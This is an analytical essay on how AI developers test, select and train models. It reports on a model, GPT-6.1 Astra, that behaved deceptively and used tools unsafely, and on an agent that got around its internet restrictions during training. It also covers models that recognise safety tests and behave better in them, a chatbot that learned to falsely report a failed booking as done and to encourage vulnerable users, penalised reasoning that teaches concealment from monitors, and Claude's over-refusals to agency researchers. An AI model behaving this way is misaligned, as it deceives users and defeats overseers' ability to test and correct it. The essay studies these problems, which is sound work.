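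### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 involved a similar conflict between persisting at a task and staying within what is permitted. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

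Mint reported that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said there is a trade-off for anything involving safety and alignment. A company that judged models only by how much work they completed might well have released this one.

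The decision is evidence that a developer's own threshold can stop a commercially important release. OpenAI announced it just before its annual developer conference, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day. However, OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so its customers still had a model to use, and the choice was easier than it would have been for a company whose only competitive model had failed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement.

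OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1, but Asianet Newsable reports that the company planned to keep the model's base and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. If GPT-6.2 came from that base, it inherited everything that the further training left unchanged, possibly including faults that the tests had missed.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI also rated it "Critical" for cyberattacks and "High" for biology and chemistry, and responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. OpenAI had withheld the earlier model because of its alignment test, but its capability thresholds allowed it to release Astra with added safeguards.

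OpenAI also paused training that September, for a different reason. On 20 September, an agent based on another model got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg. The pause delayed all of these models, including any that would have behaved well, so by itself it did not favour one over another.

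### A pause pledge and its competitors

A developer can change a threshold it sets for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

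A reasonable argument for this change is that if only one developer keeps a promise to pause, the models people use can become worse overall. Suppose two developers share the market equally, and their models misbehave in 1 and 3 of every 1,000 conversations. Users then encounter misbehaviour in an average of 2 of every 1,000 conversations. If the more careful developer pauses, falls behind and loses all its users to the other, the average rises to 3.

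The argument depends on the rival being worse and not pausing too. It also depends on harm reaching users one conversation at a time. If any sufficiently capable model might cause a catastrophe, a second developer racing to build one adds to the danger, even if the second developer is more careful than the first. And a pledge that lapses when rivals are close offers the least protection when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

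The revised policy is strong evidence that competition affected Anthropic's threshold, because its condition for pausing refers to competitors. It does not show that competition lowers every threshold, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 while competing with Anthropic for business customers. A company may find it easier to delay one product by a few weeks than to stop development for an unknown period.

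### Rules about documents and rules about behaviour

A company can't relax a law by rewriting its own policy, but many AI laws set few rules for how a model must behave. The European Union's AI Act is mainly about documents and process. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

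These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The documentation rules select for companies that can produce the documents. A sycophantic chatbot and a blunt one can have equally complete files, so these rules give neither an advantage. The duty to reduce serious risks is closer to a rule about behaviour, but the Act sets no maximum rate of deception or overstepping, so the Commission would have to decide case by case whether a model was bad enough to withdraw. Until developers know what standard it will apply, they can only guess how much safety work will be enough.

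Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. A process audit can reveal that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, which is useful if the test is a good one. But a company can follow its procedures and still release a model with a fault those procedures don't cover. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to control releases directly by barring OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable.

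China's rules on services that imitate human interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are closer to rules about behaviour. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have banned emotional manipulation, required a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide, and required services to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A legal requirement for break reminders stops a service from dropping the reminders because they reduce use.

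Companies removed whole products as the rules approached. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) describes plans to switch off agents that users had customised to resemble people. Companies could hardly have checked how each agent behaved, so harmless ones presumably disappeared along with manipulative ones. The underlying models could stay in use elsewhere, so the rules may have changed which services were available but not the weights of any model.

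### A restriction that cost Claude a customer

A government can also select models by deciding which ones to buy. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped buying Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to lift two limits on its use. The limits covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

Claude had passed the government's other tests. Defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic received a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million, when both limits were already in its terms.

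In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services include permission for any lawful use. This made the permission a threshold criterion, meaning that good performance could not make up for a vendor's refusal to grant it. At a meeting in February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

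On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said that military contractors could no longer do business with the company, and in March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Within about a week, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had begun removing or suspending Claude.

The two limits were contract terms and did not prevent Claude from doing anything. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic could have supplied the same weights under different terms, so the Pentagon was at first selecting among companies' contracts rather than their models' behaviours.

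Later court rulings brought Claude's behaviour into the dispute. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person".

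The appeals court's majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's good intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

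The refusals were probably those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin's ruling also discusses. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Refusals that help a model pass a developer's test for biological misuse can therefore count against it when a government decides what to buy.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The Pentagon's argument is serious, because a commander cannot pause an operation to negotiate with a supplier. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and the weights do not change afterwards, so it can look for such shutdowns in advance. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough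 for autonomous weapons. If Anthropic is right, a buyer that accepts only unrestricted models may be selecting for suppliers who are less open about what their models cannot do.

The two courts disagree about why the government acted, which makes it harder to tell what the government was selecting against. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Anthropic could therefore lose the contract over the restriction under either ruling, and the courts' disagreement affects only the additional penalties.

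The dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

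Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because of its terms of service. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost, quotes his objection that the terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. These exclusions are broader than the two limits in Lin's account, so the parties may still disagree about what Anthropic forbids.

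Claude has stayed in the wider market despite losing this customer. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and that they closed 17 percent above the offer price. The government also made exceptions for abilities that are hard to find elsewhere. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security holes, within weeks of the ban.

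The Pentagon's demand may still influence other developers. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to accept broader terms and to train its models to refuse less. It could confine the change to a separate version for the government, as Anthropic had done with Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work. Refusals would become rarer in public models only if developers found two versions too much trouble to maintain, or used the government version to train later public models.

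### Models that recognise a test

All these thresholds depend on a model behaving in tests as it does in use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it unprompted, or behave differently if it does.

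In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI describe training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

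Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an automated audit, the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of conversations, according to its 2025 system card. It may have recognised more tests without mentioning them. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

The problem of models recognizing safety tests had worsened by early 2026. Apollo Research found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model so often mentioned that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results were little evidence either way. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card and released the model after other checks.

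A short calculation shows how much recognition weakens a threshold. Let p be a model's rate of misbehaviour in use, q its rate when it recognises a test, and a the share of tests it recognises. The measured rate is

m = a · q + (1 − a) · p

In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so q = 0. If the limit is 10 oversteps per 1,000 tasks, a model's measured rate will on average be within the limit if its true rate is at most 10/(1 − a) per 1,000.

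| Share of tests recognised | Highest true rate that measures within the limit, per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 |
| 13 percent | 11.5 |
| 50 percent | 20 |
| 90 percent | 100 |

If a is 13 percent, the effect is small compared with the random variation in a 1,000-task trial. At 50 percent, version H from the first table would average 10 oversteps, and its chance of passing would rise from about 1 percent to about 58 percent. At 90 percent, the limit would hardly restrain a model that had learned to behave well only in tests. Nobody knows the right value of a for current models, because it depends on the test as well as the model, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

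Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra recognised the simulation, it may have attacked because nothing real was at stake. In that case q is greater than p, and the test overstates the danger.

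### Why developers should keep testing

Models that often recognise tests still fail them. GPT-6.1 Astra was one such model, and OpenAI withheld it from the public. To hide a behaviour from a test, a model has to recognise the test, connect it with the behaviour being examined and act differently, and do all this consistently over many runs. In the worst-case calculation above, a model that oversteps in 100 of 1,000 tasks would still overstep in 50 of 1,000 tests if it recognised half of them, which is five times the limit.

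Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI replays recent conversations, so the candidate model sees prompts that real users wrote. These should look less like a test than an invented story about a company with an unguarded secret. Testers can also suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, as Anthropic did, and see whether its behaviour changes. A developer could then require a low rate of unwanted behaviour both with and without this suppression.

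Thresholds can also protect traits that users and buyers would select against. In the example of the eight agents, customers who cared only about completed tasks would choose H. With the limit in place, the company loses its best-selling version but avoids the most dangerous behaviour. A law that holds every developer to the same limit has an advantage over a voluntary pledge, because no developer loses customers to a rival that ignores the limit.

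The main remaining weakness of safety checks is that they can miss rare harm. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without overstepping, its true rate of overstepping could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 test tasks without a failure, and the model would have to behave in all of them as it would in real use.

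## Training directly on the selection criterion

A developer learns from a release test or a user trial which model to keep, but not how to make a better one. The obvious remedy is to use the criterion as a training reward. For example, programmers judge a coding assistant by whether they can accept its patches, so the developer could train it on software maintainers' verdicts as well as on test results. This would probably help, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

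Training directly on the selection criterion works only if that criterion is a better proxy for what people want than the existing training objective. A maintainer's verdict is a better guide to good software than a set of tests. But people may buy a product because of a dishonest description, so a model trained on sales may become less honest.

Training also optimizes for the criterion much more strongly than selection does, because it adjusts the model's weights in response to individual answers. A flaw in the criterion may therefore do little damage when the criterion is used to choose between models, but much more when it is used as a reward.

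### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over buyers, voters and readers. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour. In the sales task, a model read an electronic product's Amazon description and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the other tasks, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, or a news article into a social media post. The instructions always required it to stay faithful to the source.

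GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, with personalities taken from a collection of characters that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each member compared two messages, wrote thoughts about them, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

El and Zou used two methods to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 8 billion weights each. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two pitches for the same product and then trains on the one that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 people in the audience thought. These thoughts are meant to show which parts of a pitch worked, since a vote shows only which pitch won.

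The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o judge whether each message was harmful. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points above 50% in the trained model's share of the votes against its untrained version.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain | Harmful before | Harmful after | Relative change |
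|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | +3.0 | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% |
| | Llama | +4.9 | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% |
| Elections: "disinformation" | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% |
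| | Llama | +2.4 | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% |
| Social media: "disinformation" | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Rejection fine-tuning had similar effects, with slightly smaller gains on average. "Disinformation" here means any number or quantity not in the source text, so a true figure from elsewhere would count. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was at least 78.

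The relative changes make some of these effects look larger than they are. The 14 percent rise in misrepresentation by Llama amounts to about 3 more misleading pitches per 1,000. The rise is also uncertain, because GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54 percent.

The paper's summary pairs the 14 percent increase in misrepresentation with a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's sales rose 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

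The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts. The number with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49 of 1,024, and all three rounds of judging agreed closely. Llama also won more readers after training, but its posts contained fewer unsupported figures, so competing for readers does not always make a model invent more.

The additional deception can't explain most of the commercial gain either. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, this would account for only 0.16 points of the 5.9-point sales gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration that the judge didn't flag. A developer that filtered out misleading pitches might keep most of the gain.

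El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. After training, 13 of the 20 harm rates they measured rose, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, but unsafe encouragement fell slightly on average. With this second audience, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent with text feedback, and the results from the rounds of judging did not overlap. This is better evidence of dishonest selling than the figure in the summary.

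In a test with real people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the one from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. That is close to the 55.9 percent it won from simulated buyers, so its persuasive skill seems to carry over to people. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

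The human check doesn't show that deceptive pitches sell better. At a rate of 2.6 percent, only about one of the 49 pitches participants saw would have been misleading. Participants also never received a product, whereas a real customer can return a phone case that turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims that simulated users accept. They also compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the harm came from rewarding popularity and how much from fine-tuning of any kind.

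Later work strengthens the case that rewarding persuasion encourages dishonesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning that rewarded them only for changing a listener's beliefs. The trained models invented facts more than four times as often per game and used over 25 percent more misaligned strategies, which can include coercion and exploiting a listener's weaknesses.

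Companies nevertheless have a good commercial reason to train on market results. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a model with 30 billion weights learned to maximise a seller's total gain from trading several products. It earned more than general models with over a trillion weights, which tended to accept low-margin deals too early. A seller can do better in such a market by waiting for the right buyer, so rewarding profit does not necessarily teach a model to lie, but it also doesn't discourage lying when it increases profit.

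### Training on whether people keep talking

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on the app's conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. This was best-of-N selection among replies, which left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

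The researchers compared three reward models in a 30-day trial with new users. One predicted whether the user would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The researchers measured all changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
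|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, so conversation length was a poor proxy even for the company's own goal of keeping users. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this result, because tempting replies can lengthen a conversation without making it more worthwhile. A user who asks for another reply is dissatisfied with the first, so an AI model that prompts fewer such requests probably gives people more of what they came for.

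None of these measures shows whether the users benefited. Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot, so they did not design their trial to test this.

Selecting among replies takes extra computing because the chatbot has to write replies that nobody sees. Choosing from 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by another 14 percent but took four times as much computing to write the replies. A company can avoid this extra computing by training the chatbot itself on the reward, which the researchers planned to do next.

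### Training that targets a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training a chatbot directly on users' approval, as OpenAI later did with thumbs-up clicks in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. They started with a version of Llama with 8 billion weights that already had safety training. Another model played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

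In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it advised people who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and learned to encourage those who wanted encouragement.

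Not every real user would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2 percent. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

An ordinary A/B test would be unlikely to select for manipulation that works on only a few users. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 50 to 90 percent among the 2 percent of users who are susceptible to it. Approval among all users then rises by only 0.8 percentage points. If overall approval is around 80 percent, a company would need about 40,000 ratings for each version to detect that difference reliably.

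User ratings that would be fairly harmless for choosing between two models can, when used for training, teach a model to manipulate a minority of users. Training uses individual ratings as well as their average, so each conversation with a susceptible user pushes the weights towards whatever won that user's approval. Conversations with other users counteract this only to the extent that the model cannot tell the two groups apart.

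The researchers tried two ways to prevent this. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. The models' scores on safety tests still improved, which could mislead a developer. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

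The users in these experiments were simulated, and the descriptions of susceptible users often said explicitly that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the descriptions did not say so. It is unclear how common such users are in reality, but Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up to Claude conversations with a potential for harm, which suggests that susceptible users exist.

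### Training on a safety audit

Training an AI system on a safety audit can make the audit less useful, even though an audit is usually a much better proxy for good behaviour than a sale or a click.

Suppose 20 percent of a developer's training runs produce a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims the developer would reject. An audit catches 80 percent of these and never rejects a good model. Of 100 models, 80 are good and pass, 16 are misaligned and fail, and 4 are misaligned and pass. So 4 of the 84 models that pass, or 4.8 percent, are misaligned.

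If a model fails the audit, the developer can discard it and start a new, independent run. The first model to pass still has a 4.8 percent chance of being misaligned, no matter how many runs it takes, because discarding failures doesn't make later models better at deceiving the audit.

Now suppose the developer rewards models for passing the audit during training. This halves the share of misaligned models to 10 percent, but the remaining misaligned models have learned what the audit tests for, so the audit catches only 20 percent of them. Of 100 models, 90 are aligned and pass, and 8 are misaligned and pass. Misaligned models therefore make up 8/98, or 8.2 percent, of those that pass. That is a higher share than without this training, even though fewer models are misaligned overall.

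*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with a search for a French speaker. If you stop strangers in the street and ask each to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you instead put up a poster offering a large prize for translating that sentence, the first to succeed may have looked it up. MacDermott concludes that a misalignment detector is useful for accepting or rejecting models, but that training on it is doomed.

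That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, compares the two methods using the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the audit × P(pass if good)/P(pass if misaligned)

Without training on the audit, the odds that a model is good rather than misaligned are 4 to 1 before the audit. A good model is 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after passing are 20 to 1. With training, the initial odds improve to 9 to 1, but a good model is only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to pass, so the odds after passing are 11.25 to 1.

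Training on the audit makes approved models safer only if it improves the initial odds that a model is aligned by a larger factor than it weakens the audit. In the example, training improves the odds by a factor of 2.25 but weakens the audit by a factor of 4. The next table keeps the share of misaligned runs after training at 10 percent and varies how many of them the audit catches.

| Misaligned models caught after training | Misaligned share of models that pass |
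|---|---|
| 80 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 55 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 20 percent | 8.2 percent |
| 0 percent | 10 percent |

Training on the selection criterion helps if the audit still catches more than 55 percent of misaligned models. If the audit catches none, training helps only if it alone reduces the share of misaligned runs below 4.8 percent.

The reply gives a reason to think training on a test might sometimes achieve this. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, so rewarding good behaviour at that stage could shape what the model later values. Few models would then have any reason to fool the final audit, even though doing so would be easy. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question that can't be settled using the formula.

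Keeping the audit out of training protects users only if the company is willing to act on a failure. In the example, the developer has to discard about one run in six, which may be unacceptable if a run costs billions of dollars. A company that would release its first model whatever the audit found is better off training on the audit, because this cuts its risk from 20 to 10 percent.

New runs are also rarely independent, since the same people usually train them with similar methods. Suppose a developer's recipe is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that a sound recipe never produces a misaligned model while a faulty one produces them 40 percent of the time. The average rate of misalignment is still 20 percent. But a failed audit now proves that the recipe is faulty, and the next model from that recipe that passes has an 11.8 percent chance of being misaligned. After a failure, the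 developer should change the recipe rather than just run it again.

Changing the recipe in response to results can also gradually weaken the audit, as developers learn which changes help a model pass. MacDermott accepts this but points out that it has been a much smaller problem in machine learning than training on the test itself. One pass or fail result in this example provides about 0.6 bits of information on average, which leaves far less room to learn how to beat the audit than rewarding every response does.

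MacDermott also concedes that an audit cannot make up for training methods that rarely work. If only 1 percent of runs produce a good model, and good models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 98 percent of the models that pass will still be misaligned. Several audits that fail in different ways could do much better than one.

### Faults that a developer already knows about

If a developer refuses to train on the faults its audits find, those faults will remain. A company whose assistant invents sources would have trouble justifying to customers that it left the fault in place to keep its test reliable. Discarding the model and training a new one may not work either if the fault is common, since every training run may produce it.

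*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) makes a broader case for training on such findings. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and the monitors are programs that check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The post argues that developers already train on proxies for good behaviour whenever they reward answers that look good to a human or an AI judge. It describes current models as fairly well behaved in most situations and cites this as evidence that the method has worked so far.

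The main objection is that penalising visible misbehaviour has sometimes taught models to conceal it. The post acknowledges this danger and suggests more careful responses than a simple penalty. For example, if a coding assistant passes a faulty test by cheating, the developer can fix the test, or leave the episode out of training so that cheating isn't rewarded. The developer can also identify the principle the assistant broke and train it to follow that principle in many other situations. These methods give the model more practice at behaving well and less at evading a particular detector.

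The right response also depends on the fault. The post supports training away careless work and cheating on tests more than it supports training away scheming, in which a model deliberately works against its developer while hiding its aims. A developer that catches a model scheming should probably not release it, because a model that hides its aims is the most likely to pass a retest without having changed.

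### Keeping some checks out of training

A developer can train on some of its tests and hold out the rest to check the results. The developer then has less to train on, but without held-out tests it can't tell whether the training worked.

In the audit example, 98 percent of models pass after training because 10 percent are misaligned and the audit catches 20 percent of those. The developer would see the same pass rate if training had cut the misaligned share to 2.5 percent and the audit still caught 80 percent of misaligned models. Among the models that passed, the misaligned share would be 8.2 percent in the first case and about 0.5 percent in the second.

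A second audit that was not used in training can tell the two cases apart. If it also catches 80 percent of misaligned models, it will reject 8 percent of all models in the first case and 2 percent in the second. Few developers train enough large models to measure these shares, but developers can make the same comparison with thousands of responses from a single model.

This works only if the held-out check fails in different ways from the test used in training. If both flag the same suspicious phrases, a model that learns to avoid those phrases will pass both. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem with Astra by including attacks from a model that had produced none of the training data. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends choosing training and evaluation tests whose errors overlap as little as possible, but measuring the overlap is hard because it requires knowing which misbehaviour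 each test missed.

A developer also has to make sure that a held-out check stays out of training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a failure to do so. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward system in about 8 percent of training episodes. If reasoning that looks bad lowers the reward, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions.

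The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. It is unclear how much these errors changed the models' behaviour. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on the written reasoning. One researcher guesses in Redwood's post that other parts of Anthropic's training did more than these errors to make the reasoning less revealing.

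According to Redwood Research, inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have revealed the larger error. That error affected 8 percent of episodes, so the chance of missing it would be only about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same inspection would miss it about 99 percent of the time. For such cases, Redwood suggests an automatic test in which a program alters only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes.

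## Copying, inheritance and retirement

A developer's choice of model, whatever the criteria, affects later models only if they inherit something from the chosen model. The successor to a popular assistant may inherit its weights or only its name. This depends on the developer's decisions and sometimes on outsiders who copy the model.

### What one model can take from another

Suppose users like an assistant because it tells them bluntly when a plan is bad. If its developer copies the weights, the copy will be exactly as blunt as the original until someone trains it further. Whoever has a copy decides what to do with it, and anyone can download a copy of an open model, whose weights are public.

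The developer could instead train a new model on the old one's answers. Copying the answers preserves their text exactly, but the new model learns only the bluntness they show, and may learn it imperfectly. Anyone who can question the assistant, including a competitor, can collect such answers.

Reusing the training recipe is less certain to reproduce the bluntness, which may have resulted from a random seed. The developer's engineers decide what to keep. Outsiders can seldom copy a recipe because companies rarely publish one in full.

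Written guidelines such as OpenAI's Model Spec pass word for word from one model to the next unless the company revises them. But two models trained on the same sentence about honesty may follow it to different degrees.

The persona, the character that users recognise, is the hardest part to pass on, because it results from all the rest and a developer can't copy it separately. A company can also give a familiar name to a model that behaves differently, as when ChatGPT users found the colder GPT-5 under the same name in August 2025.

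### Family trees of open models

Open models leave a public record of their descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many of the models are labelled with their parent, so the researchers could reconstruct family trees. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 5 were fine-tuned and 13 were quantised, which means their weights were stored less precisely so that they could run on smaller computers. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own.

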